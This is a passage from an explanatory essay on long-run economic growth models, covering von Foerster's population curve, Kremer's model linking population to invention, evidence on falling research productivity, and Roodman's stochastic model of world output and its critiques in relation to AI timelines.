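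Rocha is not a neutral witness, because von Foerster supported his early career and wrote letters for his graduate school application. But he discussed the paper with von Foerster, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, published in 1960, supports part of his account. It explained that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady. This would mean cutting the birth rate roughly in half, perhaps by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

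According to Gibbs, Cohen criticized von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is slightly unfair, since the paper argued that humanity could take control of its own fertility. But the authors thought this would require deliberate social control and would get harder with every year of delay. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level. That is about the size of change they had named, but it happened without any worldwide control of the kind they had in mind.

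Their failure is strong evidence against extrapolating population from its own past. A curve that had stayed within about a fifth of the recorded figures for almost two centuries was wrong by a factor of 25 less than three decades later. If Rocha is right about the lesson, it applies equally to the dates when fitted curves for output become infinite, including the median date of 2047 from Roodman's fit.

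The fall in births broke one link in the feedback behind the curve, the link from output to people. Population totals can't show whether more people still produce more ideas, which is the other link, because the formula combines both in a single exponent.

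## Why would more people make growth speed up?

In 1960 Simon Kuznets pointed out that a larger population produces more ideas because it contains more potential inventors, whose discoveries everyone can use. Ester Boserup proposed in 1965 that hunger forces people to adopt better methods of producing food when the population outgrows what their current methods can supply. Ronald Lee combined Boserup's mechanism with Malthus's in a 1988 model of accelerating growth. As Roodman notes, Lee's equations give double exponentials, which have no blow-up date.

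Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) built on Lee's work but used Kuznets's explanation of where ideas come from. Kremer reasoned that if need drove invention, people should have invented less as they grew richer, but invention sped up as incomes rose. In his model, ideas come from luck and ability, so a larger population produces more of them.

### Kremer's model

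Output depends on technology, people and land:

Y = A·P^α·T^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, P is population and T is land. Land is fixed, so we can set T to 1. The exponent 1 − α is the land share, roughly the fraction of output paid to landowners as rent. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate for a poor farming economy. Landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop, and some people work outside farming even in very poor economies.

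Dividing by P gives income per person:

Y/P = A/P^(1−α)

More people on the same land means less for each of them. With a land share of one third, doubling the population cuts income per person by 21%, and technology has to improve by 26% to make up the loss.

Kremer first assumes that population adjusts to income immediately, so that in a Malthusian economy income per person never changes. P^(1−α) must then rise in step with A, which in percentage terms means

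growth rate of P = (growth rate of A)/(1 − α)

With a land share of one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

The other half of the loop runs from people to technology. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of a useful idea whatever the size of the population, and that each idea improves technology by the same percentage:

growth rate of A = c·P

where c measures research productivity per person. This step depends on ideas being nonrival. If an idea could help only the village that thought of it, a world with twice as many villages would improve no faster.

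Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of P = c·P/(1 − α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, almost exactly the value von Foerster and his colleagues found by fitting a curve. Kremer derived it from assumptions about farming, births and invention, so readers can question each assumption separately.

The equation describes a population that shares its ideas, which can span several countries. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer because it could use technology from everywhere. China is a harder case because, as Garfinkel notes, during the Industrial Revolution it had about 30 times as many people as Britain, yet historians usually credit it with negligible technological progress.

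Kremer allows for populous countries that invent little by letting research productivity rise with income. A larger population then has more potential inventors, but each is poorer and so less productive. If land's share of income is one third, a rise in population not caused by better technology slows technological progress only if a person's chance of inventing something increases faster than the cube of income. In the long run this effect disappears, because Malthusian pressure holds income constant while population grows. The model can therefore accommodate such countries, but it can't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain.

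### The condition for acceleration

The simple model assumes that the thousandth idea is as easy to find as the first, and that it adds as much in percentage terms. Kremer also works with a more general equation, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = c·P^ψ·A^φ

The exponent ψ measures how progress responds to research effort. It equals 1 if twice as many people make twice as much progress. It is lower if they often duplicate each other's work, and higher if they gain from specialising and exchanging ideas, as Kuznets thought people did in cities.

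The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. If φ = 1, each idea raises technology by a fixed percentage, as in the simple model. If φ = 0, each idea adds a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If φ is negative, each idea adds less than the one before.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = c·P^ψ/A^(1−φ)

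A growing population raises the top of this fraction. As long as φ is below 1, better technology raises the bottom. To see which rises faster, recall that A moves in step with P^(1−α) in a Malthusian economy. We can therefore replace A^(1−φ) with P^((1−φ)(1−α)), leaving out a constant. The growth rates of technology and population are then both proportional to P^B, where

B = ψ − (1 − φ)(1 − α)

Growth accelerates if B is above zero, that is, if

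ψ > (1 − φ)(1 − α)

The land share determines how much technology must improve before the population can double. If that share is small, a small improvement feeds many more people, so the number of inventors rises a lot while the remaining ideas become only slightly harder to find. With ψ = 1, φ = 0 and a land share of one third, B is two thirds, so growth still accelerates towards a blow-up date.

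Later work often writes λ for ψ and β for 1 − φ. Research productivity falls by β% when technology improves by 1%. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research, and the condition for acceleration in a Malthusian economy is that r exceeds the land share.

The same formula allows for a rival explanation in which technology's growth rate depends on the existing level of technology but not on population. If ψ = 0, φ = 4 and the land share is one third, B is again 1, and the population record would look the same. But every doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such acceleration. He concludes that φ can't be above 1 in modern conditions, and thinks it implausible that it was about 4 until recently and then fell sharply. If φ is at most 1 and B is about 1, then ψ must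 be about 1 or higher.

### Did larger populations grow faster?

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990, which divide history into 37 periods. He regressed the growth rate in each period on the population at its start. If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of population, the slope would be zero and the intercept positive. The simple model requires a positive slope and an intercept of zero.

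The table gives his results, with standard errors in brackets. The slope is the rise in annual growth, in percentage points, for each additional billion people.

| Periods used | Weighting | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 | Equal | 0.524 (0.026) | −0.002 (0.036) |
| 27 since 200 BC | Equal | 0.537 (0.033) | −0.032 (0.054) |
| All 37 | Longer periods count more | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.0004 (0.001) |
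| 27 since 200 BC | Longer periods count more | 0.548 (0.038) | −0.057 (0.025) |
| 11 of about 200 years each | Equal | 1.11 (0.155) | −0.190 (0.060) |

The slope is many times its standard error in every row, and the intercept is close to zero in most of them. The first row's figures imply growth of about 0.09% a year in the time of Christ and 1.6% in 1960, while the population estimates give 0.06% and 2%. The last slope is about twice the others because the regression uses only the population at the start of each 200-year period, and both population and its growth rate rise a good deal during that time.

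Kremer then let the exponent vary instead of fixing it at 1. His estimates of the exponent, B, ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the data stopped in 1960 or 1980. He advised treating these figures with caution because a wide range of exponents fitted almost equally well.

This is good evidence that growth was faster when there were more people, but weaker evidence that the relationship held throughout history. Garfinkel points out that a population with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also produce a clearly positive exponent. Kremer answers that growth had sped up long before 1700. By his figures, it was below 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, then 0.037% until the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600. The second increase depends on ancient population figures that could easily be wrong by half.

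Roodman also defends the regressions by pointing out that Kremer tested whether the errors behaved like random noise. A curve of the wrong shape would tend to be too high for several periods in a row and then too low. Some of the errors did come in such runs, however. Kremer suspected a break around 200 BC and suggested it might reflect the settlement of new land in earlier times.

Even a perfect fit would not show what caused what, because many things besides population changed over time. Kremer therefore looked for places that had shared no ideas with the rest of the world.

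### Five regions separated by the sea

The ice caps melted at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, and the rising sea flooded the land bridges between several regions. People in the Old World (Eurasia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another until after 1500. If all five regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors, so they should have advanced faster and ended up more densely populated.

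In 1500, the regions ranked in technology as Kremer's model predicts. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians were too, but they lacked spear-throwers, boomerangs and bone needles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

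Kremer also calculated how dense each population should have been. He assumed 0.031 people per square kilometre everywhere in 10,000 BC, and set research productivity so that the result matched the Old World's density.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
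| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |

Australia has more than 100 times Tasmania's area but a similar population density, while the Old World has only eleven times Australia's area but more than 150 times its density. The model reproduces this odd pattern because, under hyperbolic growth, a larger starting population makes little difference for thousands of years and then a very large one.

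The predicted densities match the estimates less well in size than in order. The predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. To match the Old World, Kremer had to assume that each additional billion people raised growth by 3.35 percentage points, over six times the slope in his main regression. He suggests several possible reasons, including that the population figure for 10,000 BC is too low. If the true figure was 10 million and Africa south of the Sahara counts as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

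Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the four regions that still had inhabitants would fall into this order by chance once in 24 times, or once in 120 with Flinders Island included. Those odds hold only if land area brings no advantage except a larger population. But a large continent also has more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, and more varied climates. The Old World could have come first for these reasons even if more inventors made no difference, and five cases are too few to separate the explanations.

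Tasmania is more informative, because its people had once shared a landmass and a way of life with mainland Australians. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability. Differences in wild species can't easily explain that loss, but a population of a few thousand might lose a skill because too few people practised it. This supports a link between population size and technology, but mainly for very small populations. It doesn't show that a world of 400 million should innovate twice as fast as a world of 200 million. Kremer's basic model doesn't allow for forgetting, which is why it predicts survivors on Flinders Island.

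### Falling research productivity

Modern data on research appear to contradict the simple model. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared productivity growth with research effort. They found that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They report falling research productivity wherever they looked.

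Their main estimate of β for the United States economy since 1930 is 3.1, which means that each 1% improvement in technology raised the research effort needed for further percentage improvements by about 3.1%. Garfinkel observes that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if we estimate its parameters from recent data such as these.

Since β is 1 − φ, a land share of one third makes the right-hand side of the condition 3.1 × 1/3, or about 1.03. Bloom and colleagues assume in their estimate that research output is proportional to effort, so ψ is 1. This is slightly too small to meet the condition, and B is −0.03.

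With a negative B, population keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. In this case, each doubling of the population would lower the rate by about 2%. World population doubled between nine and ten times between 10,000 BC and 1960, so the rate should have fallen by about a fifth. Instead, in Kremer's data, the rate rose from less than 0.01% a year to 2%. If β had been 3.1 throughout history, something other than the feedback between people and ideas must have caused the acceleration.

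The estimate is close enough to the threshold that small changes in method can move it to the other side. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of graduates. But as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so wages for a given level of talent may have risen faster than the average graduate's wage. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), they allow for this by adding 1% a year to wage growth, and β falls to 2.5. If they use output per person instead of wages, β is 2.6. Either figure would put B back above zero.

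The land share matters just as much. Roodman calls the contradiction between falling research productivity and accelerating growth more apparent than real. In his illustrative model, a richer economy also accumulates equipment and skills, and only a tenth of output depends on fixed natural resources. Growth in this model accelerates unless φ is below −9. Roodman reworked Bloom and colleagues' data to suit his model, in which research uses output instead of researchers' time, and got a φ of about −3, which corresponds to a β of 4.

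The next table applies the condition to several values of β, with ψ = 1 throughout.

| Case | β | B if land share is 1/3 | B if land share is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each idea adds a fixed percentage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each idea adds a fixed amount | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| US farming, adjusted wages | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| US economy, adjusted wages | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| US economy, main estimate | 3.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
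| US economy, Roodman's version | 4.0 | −0.33 | 0.60 |

Roodman chose a tenth for illustration, but it may be too low for societies in which nearly everyone farmed. The right figure probably lies between the two columns, where growth would still accelerate under most of these estimates, though more slowly than in Kremer's simple model. Estimates for individual products vary much more. With the same wage adjustment, β is 0.2 for Moore's law and as high as 6.4 for corn.

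Other economists dispute whether ideas are getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object to defining an idea so that a constant flow of ideas produces a constant percentage rate of growth. Under that definition, ideas would count as getting harder to find if each one added the same fixed amount, although the second row of the table shows that growth could still accelerate strongly in that case. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) describes research that followed patenting by US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose. But technology in Kremer's equation means productivity, so more patents would help only if they raised productivity.

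An estimate based on data from 1930 to 2015 may not apply to ancient farmers. Kremer instead combined modern growth with the long-run record. He assumed that technology was growing 2% a year and population 1%, and that B had been 1 in Malthusian times. This gave ψ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, and so a β of only 0.6.

The gap between 0.6 and 3.1 comes largely from what each estimate counts as research effort. Kremer counted everyone, while Bloom and colleagues counted spending on research, which grew much faster than population. Before laboratories existed, farmers and craftsmen developed new methods as they worked, and no budget recorded their effort. If paid researchers partly replaced them, spending figures overstate the growth in effort, and the resulting estimate of β is too high.

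The long-run record can also serve as evidence about β. If B was close to 1 for thousands of years and ψ was 1, then β was close to zero, so returns to research were roughly constant over that time. Roodman's lower B of 0.55 would imply a β of about 1.35 with a land share of one third, still less than half the modern estimate. On this reading, the fall in research productivity is recent, or at least much steeper than it used to be. But this argument assumes the feedback in order to work out β, so it only shows which values would make the model fit. Testing the model would require a separate measure of how productive ancient inventors were.

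### Growth without invention

Garfinkel also doubts that invention was the main source of growth before the industrial era. He draws on histories of China between about AD 200 and 1800, and attributes much of its growth to new crops. The first was an early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and maize and potatoes came later from the Americas. Farmers also drained marshes for rice paddies and terraced hillsides, while wider markets allowed better use of what people already produced. New machines and better farming methods seem to have mattered less.

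The new crops are only partly an exception to the model. Ancient American farmers had bred maize from a wild grass, and its arrival in China spread their discovery to more people, as should happen with a nonrival idea. Kremer's argument allows for such very long delays. But the date of the transfer depended on Columbus's voyage, so the burst of growth that followed is poor evidence that China's own population had become more inventive.

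Terraces and drained marshes are a bigger problem for Kremer's model, because it holds land fixed. If people could add good farmland as fast as their numbers grew, population could rise without new ideas. Some of the growth that Kremer attributes to technology may have come from extending known methods to new land.

Climate is another possible explanation for the period before farming. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* describes innovation as needing the stimulus of climate shocks until people domesticated plants and animals, then depending less and less on those shocks. People were foragers for about 99% of the million years in Kremer's series.

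Roodman replies that economists define technology broadly, as anything that affects how much a society gets from its resources, including its laws and customs. A larger population may contain more societies that try out different arrangements, and others can copy the ones that work. Garfinkel doubts that institutions and cultures accumulate as ideas do. He also describes a thought experiment, which he admits is slightly unfair to Kremer. If later ideas are even a little harder to find than earlier ones, then hunter-gatherers in 10,000 BC with a population as large as that of 2020 should innovate faster than we do. Most people would expect the lack of writing, schools and trade to hold them back, but none of these appears separately in the equation.

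These objections weaken Kremer's account of where growth came from more than his account of why it accelerated. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the economic historian Anton Howes notes that gains from sources such as conquest and lower tariffs are finite, since a country eventually runs out of land to conquer and can't cut a tariff below zero. A new crop or a wider market can likewise produce a surge that lasts for centuries. As with S-curves, growth accelerates only if such surges keep getting larger or more frequent, and that pattern would need an explanation.

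## What does the model predict once chance is included?

Roodman's model of GWP carries the effects of chance events forward in time. None of the curves described so far accounts for such events properly. A plague leaves fewer people to have ideas and an early invention leaves more, so either can change later growth. Roodman wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019.

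Roodman offers the model as an outside view. Someone taking an outside view of a project asks how long similar projects took, while someone taking an inside view thinks through the project's steps. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasts improve when people use both.

An inside view of the world economy starts from present conditions. Population growth is slowing, income per person in the United States has risen by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and growth in countries that are catching up will slow as they get richer. Roodman thinks these trends point to world growth of 2.5% a year or less. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) cites a survey in which experts expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, but the survey's organisers had shown them growth figures only for the twentieth century.

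The outside view is based on the whole record. In Roodman's data, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second took about five hundred, so a third such rise might take only decades.

This outside view is weaker than that of a project planner, who can look up hundreds of finished projects. There is only one world economy, so Roodman has to treat successive periods of its history as the cases and assume that they all followed the same rule.

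### Why an error term is not enough

The simplest way to allow for chance is to fit a smooth curve and treat each gap between the curve and the data as a random error. This method implies that a shock has no lasting effect, because the curve predicts the same population for 1500 whether or not a plague struck in 1348.

Kremer avoided this by predicting growth in each period from the population at its start, but Roodman finds a subtler inconsistency in Kremer's regressions. Suppose that growth over five years depends on the starting population plus a random error. If the error in the first five years is positive, the population ends up larger, which makes growth faster in the next five. The first error therefore affects growth over the full ten years twice, once directly and once through the extra growth it causes. A regression that applies the same rule to ten-year periods, with a single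 error added at the end, leaves out the second effect.

The omission matters because hyperbolic growth magnifies early luck. In the table, B is 1, and the economy without a shock starts growing at 1% a year, so its blow-up comes after 100 years. The other two economies follow the same equation, but one starts 10% larger and the other 10% smaller.

| Years elapsed | Size without shock | Size after a 10% gain | Size after a 10% loss |
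|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 5 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 90 | 10 | 110 | 4.7 |

Under exponential growth, a 10% lead from good luck would still be 10% after ninety years. In this model it becomes an elevenfold lead, while a 10% setback leaves the economy about half the size it would otherwise have been. The possible outcomes therefore have a long upper tail, which an ordinary error term doesn't produce.

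### A model with shocks built in

Roodman's equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

where Y is GWP and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The first term is the hyperbolic growth from earlier sections, which he interprets as society reinvesting part of its output in whatever makes it productive. The second is depreciation. Buildings decay and people forget skills, so δ is normally negative.

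The last term adds chance. In it, dW is a random step, equally likely to be up or down and independent of all earlier steps, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Mathematicians call such a process a diffusion. Each random step changes Y, and the new Y determines growth in the next instant. Growth over a decade or a millennium is the sum of these small steps, so the same rule applies to periods of any length. This makes the model suitable for unevenly spaced data like this series, in which the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

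Roodman chose the square root for convenience. It lets him rewrite the equation in terms of X = Y^(−B), which then follows a process that William Feller solved in 1951 and that people now use in finance. GWP becomes infinite if X reaches zero. Without shocks or depreciation, X falls by the same amount every year, and the time left until it reaches zero is X/(s·B). With shocks, X moves both up and down.

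### Why steady growth has to be assumed

Roodman argues that his equation is more than a convenient curve because it is closely related to a standard theory of growth. In the 1950s Robert Solow modelled an economy that combines labour, capital and technology, and later versions of the model added skills. People invest part of output in new capital and training, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the model doesn't explain.

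These fixed rates determine how fast the economy can grow. Suppose output is A·K^0.3, where K is capital and technology A improves by 1% a year whatever happens. If capital grows faster than output for a while, each new machine adds less output and investment can't sustain that pace. Capital and output both settle at a growth rate of 1%/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4% a year. Output grows steadily because the model assumes that technology does.

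Roodman instead lets output affect every input. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the number of units the economy was producing when that generation began.

After one generation, each input has doubled. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, each input gains 4 units and reaches 6, so output is 6 × 6, or 36. After one more generation, each input is 42 and output is 1,764. Output has grown fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation, which is exponential growth.

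With one variable, the growth rate is s·y^B + δ, so if y is growing, the rate can stay constant only if B is exactly zero. With several inputs, the growth rate of each depends on a product of powers of all of them, and growth is steady only if the changes in those powers cancel exactly. Roodman finds that such a model otherwise tends to explode or decay.

Small differences in starting conditions can decide whether an economy explodes or decays. He simulated two economies with a population of 1 and slightly different starting amounts of technology, capital and skills, 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The second economy decayed. The first barely changed for a long time and then exploded around 1800, because he had chosen its starting value to produce that date.

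This argument shows that steady growth needs an explanation, but not that it is temporary. Income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for well over a century. Charles Jones traces this to population growth, but Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

Davidson agrees that most models produce steady growth only by an unexplained coincidence. But he is about 75% confident in an account like Jones's, in which an exponentially growing number of researchers offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, which partly answers Roodman's objection. However, this account doesn't predict steady growth forever, because growth in income per person slows once the number of researchers grows more slowly.

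### The fit to twelve thousand years of output

Roodman's preferred data cover 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. He looked for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the series most probable, taking each figure as given when predicting the next. The oldest figures count about a third as much as modern ones.

Roodman tested this method on simulated histories in which the true B was 0.552. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for a method like Kremer's. He acknowledges that the test was bound to favour his method because his own model had generated the histories, but it shows how much precision the older method could lose.

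The estimate of B for the actual data is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Depreciation is too small to distinguish from zero. A version of the model without the hyperbolic term fits so much worse that Roodman rejects exponential growth.

Roodman then used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories from 10,000 BCE. Chance makes them differ enormously. Of the twenty he plots, one blows up by 3000 BCE, and others still haven't by 5000 CE. The median blow-up year is 1527 CE, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years.

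When the model starts from the actual GWP of 2019, chance has much less time to affect the outcome. The median blow-up year is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. Roodman puts the probability that GWP never blows up at about 10^−69.

That number is so small because the model has only two possible endings. GWP either explodes or decays towards nothing, and it tends to decay only when depreciation exceeds reinvestment. With the fitted values, that happens below a GWP of about $69 million, roughly a millionth of its 2019 level. So the 10^−69 is in effect the chance that random shocks shrink the world economy about a millionfold before it takes off.

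The model's probability of a blow-up depends on the equation still applying, so it doesn't measure how confident anyone should be in a takeoff. If there is even a 1% chance that the equation no longer applies and growth will stay moderate, the probability of no blow-up is at least 1%. The standard error of 8 years also covers only uncertainty about the equation's constants, not about whether the equation applies.

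### How much the date depends on the data

The table gives Roodman's results for other data, with standard errors in brackets where he reports them.

| Data used | Scale effect B | Median blow-up year |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
| The same, with a figure for every year after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| GWP since 1 million BCE | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
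| The same, with a figure for every year after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| Preferred data, older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's GWP series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |

Errors in the ancient figures matter little if they all go in one direction. To test this, Roodman multiplied or divided the GWP of 10,000 BCE by about 2.7, with smaller changes for later dates, and the predicted date of the blow-up moved by only three or four years. GWP has grown by a factor of 46,000 since then, so a factor of 2.7 at the beginning barely changes the overall trend. Shifting all the figures together doesn't test whether growth between the ancient dates was as gradual as it appears in the series, which is a harder question.

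The economist Brad De Long estimated ancient incomes differently, based on how fast population was growing. When both series end in 2000, using his moves the blow-up from 2031 to 2022, which has already passed.

The choice of modern data affects the date more than shifting thousands of years of ancient estimates does. Using every year after 1950 instead of one year per decade delays the blow-up by 26 years. Roodman prefers the decade figures because recessions and recoveries make growth partly reverse itself from year to year, which could bias B downwards. This is a reasonable concern, and the versions with yearly data also do worse on his tests of fit.

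When the preferred data series is cut off in 2000, the median blow-up date is 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moves it to 2047, a delay of 16 years. If growth were following the hyperbola, new data would leave the date roughly unchanged. With a steady growth rate, the date moves one year later every year, which is close to what happened.

The population result has the same problem, more severely, because population growth has fallen by about half since 1968. Roodman also considers his model less suitable for population, which doesn't grow by reinvesting itself. The model does worst for income per person, where the median history starting in 10,000 BCE reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

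The million-year data have a different weakness. In the version with yearly modern figures, an economy that starts where ours did in 1 million BCE has about a 98% chance of never taking off. One of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman offers two explanations. Humanity may have been very lucky, and without that luck no one would be here to study the question, or the model may be substantially incomplete. The second seems more likely, because the model uses one set of constants for the time before and after people had language. This is one reason he prefers to start in 10,000 BCE.

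### Where the model fails

We can test a model that includes chance by checking whether surprising outcomes happen as often as it predicts. For each date, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths to that date, and noted where actual GWP ranked among them. If the model is right, the ranks should be spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and knowing one rank should not help predict the next.

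GWP in 1820 ranked at the 95th percentile of the model's paths starting in 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then accounted for the earlier surprises. Since 1960, growth has been slower than expected, with four low ranks in a row from 1990. In the preferred fit to the whole series, the ranks are spread evenly enough to pass a standard test, though Roodman suspects this may only be because there are so few. They fail the test of independence because ranks tend to be close to the ones before them.

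So growth in the nineteenth century probably departed from its earlier pattern in a way that random shocks don't explain, and in the late twentieth century it departed in the opposite direction. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the paths that begin in 10,000 BCE, but those paths can take off thousands of years apart, so a series can stay near the middle and still depart from the model for a century at a time.

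The blow-up formula shows how far the model is from present conditions. Turned round, it gives the growth rate as 1 divided by B times the time left. From 2019 to 2047 is 28 years, so

g = 1/(0.552 × 28) ≈ 6.5% a year

This is a deterministic approximation that treats the median date as if there were no further shocks. In Roodman's data, GWP actually grew by 2.9% from 2018 to 2019.

This discrepancy arises because the model predicts growth only from the size of the economy. Two economies of the same size have the same expected growth, even if one has been growing twice as fast as the other for decades. Recent slow growth can affect the forecast only by slightly changing the constants, which also have to fit the previous twelve thousand years.

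The same approximation gives the growth the model implies for earlier periods. The time left at any past level of GWP is 28 years multiplied by (GWP in 2019/GWP at that time)^0.552. The table compares the resulting growth with Roodman's data.

| Period | Growth implied by the fit (% a year) | Recorded growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
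| 1913–1950 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2010 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

Because this calculation uses constants fitted to the whole series, recorded growth falls below the implied rate only after 1980, later than in Roodman's stricter test. The main problem is that implied growth keeps rising, while recorded growth peaked in the 1960s and has since stayed between 3% and 4%. One decade below the implied rate could be a shock, but the gap has mostly widened for four decades, which looks more like a change in how the economy grows.

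The model also makes the world economy far too erratic. At the 2019 level of GWP, Roodman's fitted values imply a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in yearly growth, but in his data, yearly growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. The equation ties the size of shocks to the size of the economy through the same exponent B, and Roodman warns that this could misstate how random history was.

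### Explosion or collapse

Besides the delays in spreading inventions, Roodman considers two other things that the model leaves out. The model fixes the shares of output that go into each input, but people might save, consume or protect resources very differently if growth became extreme. It also omits the energy that all production uses.

To explore the second, he added natural resources to his simulation of an economy with several inputs. Sunlight replenishes them by 0.1% a year, and production uses them up in proportion to output. At first, the growing stock of resources helps, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier. Then output rises so fast that it depletes the resources. Output depends on resources raised to the power 0.1, so it approaches zero as they do, however much technology and capital there is.

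Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, since people might switch to other resources before the old ones ran out. The simulation does show that a model can match a long acceleration without predicting infinite output. But it provides little evidence about how likely a collapse is, because he chose the depletion rate for illustration and didn't estimate it from data.

He concludes more broadly that the infinity is a sign of instability. GWP might soar, plunge or do one after the other, and he lists pandemics, nuclear winter and an AI disaster among the possible causes of a collapse. He thinks economists' focus on steady growth makes the future look safer than it is.

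The fit to GWP is evidence that growth tends to accelerate, but it implies almost no chance of a collapse from the present level. The reasons to take collapse seriously come from the simulation with resources and from knowledge of particular dangers, which is an inside view.

### Why 2047 is not a forecast

Davidson, who was Roodman's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked when growth would first reach 30% a year under the model. The median is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Growth of 30% a year is at least conceivable, unlike infinite output, so this date is more useful to examine. Davidson gives two main reasons not to rely on it.

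The first is the fall in births. The theory behind the model assumes that more output leads to more people, and falling births broke that link. Davidson dates the break to around 1880 in developed countries and argues that growth should then have stopped accelerating, so the low growth of recent decades is to be expected. He would trust the model's predictions again if AI systems could replace human workers.

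This defence preserves the theory but undermines the predicted date. If the feedback works only when AI can replace workers, we can't use a model in which the feedback has always worked to predict when such AI will arrive. The date of 2047 would then be roughly when output would have become infinite if nothing had interrupted the feedback.

The second reason doesn't depend on any theory of growth. Models like Roodman's typically imply that the economy should already be growing by about 7% a year. Davidson built an alternative, the growth multiplier model, which keeps the historical tendency for growth to speed up but starts from the 3.5% average of the previous twenty years. This delays his estimate for 30% growth by about 40 years. He gives this model more weight than Roodman's even when relying only on the historical record, so an outside view can give a date later than the 2040s.

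A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, also advises against using the model to predict transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on a very large scale. It favors forecasts that use more specific evidence about AI, but argues that the model is still useful for answering people who dismiss such a change as inconsistent with historical trends. That answer depends on whether growth accelerated throughout the record or only jumped a few times, not on the exact date the model predicts.

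## Do the records show one long acceleration or a few separate jumps?

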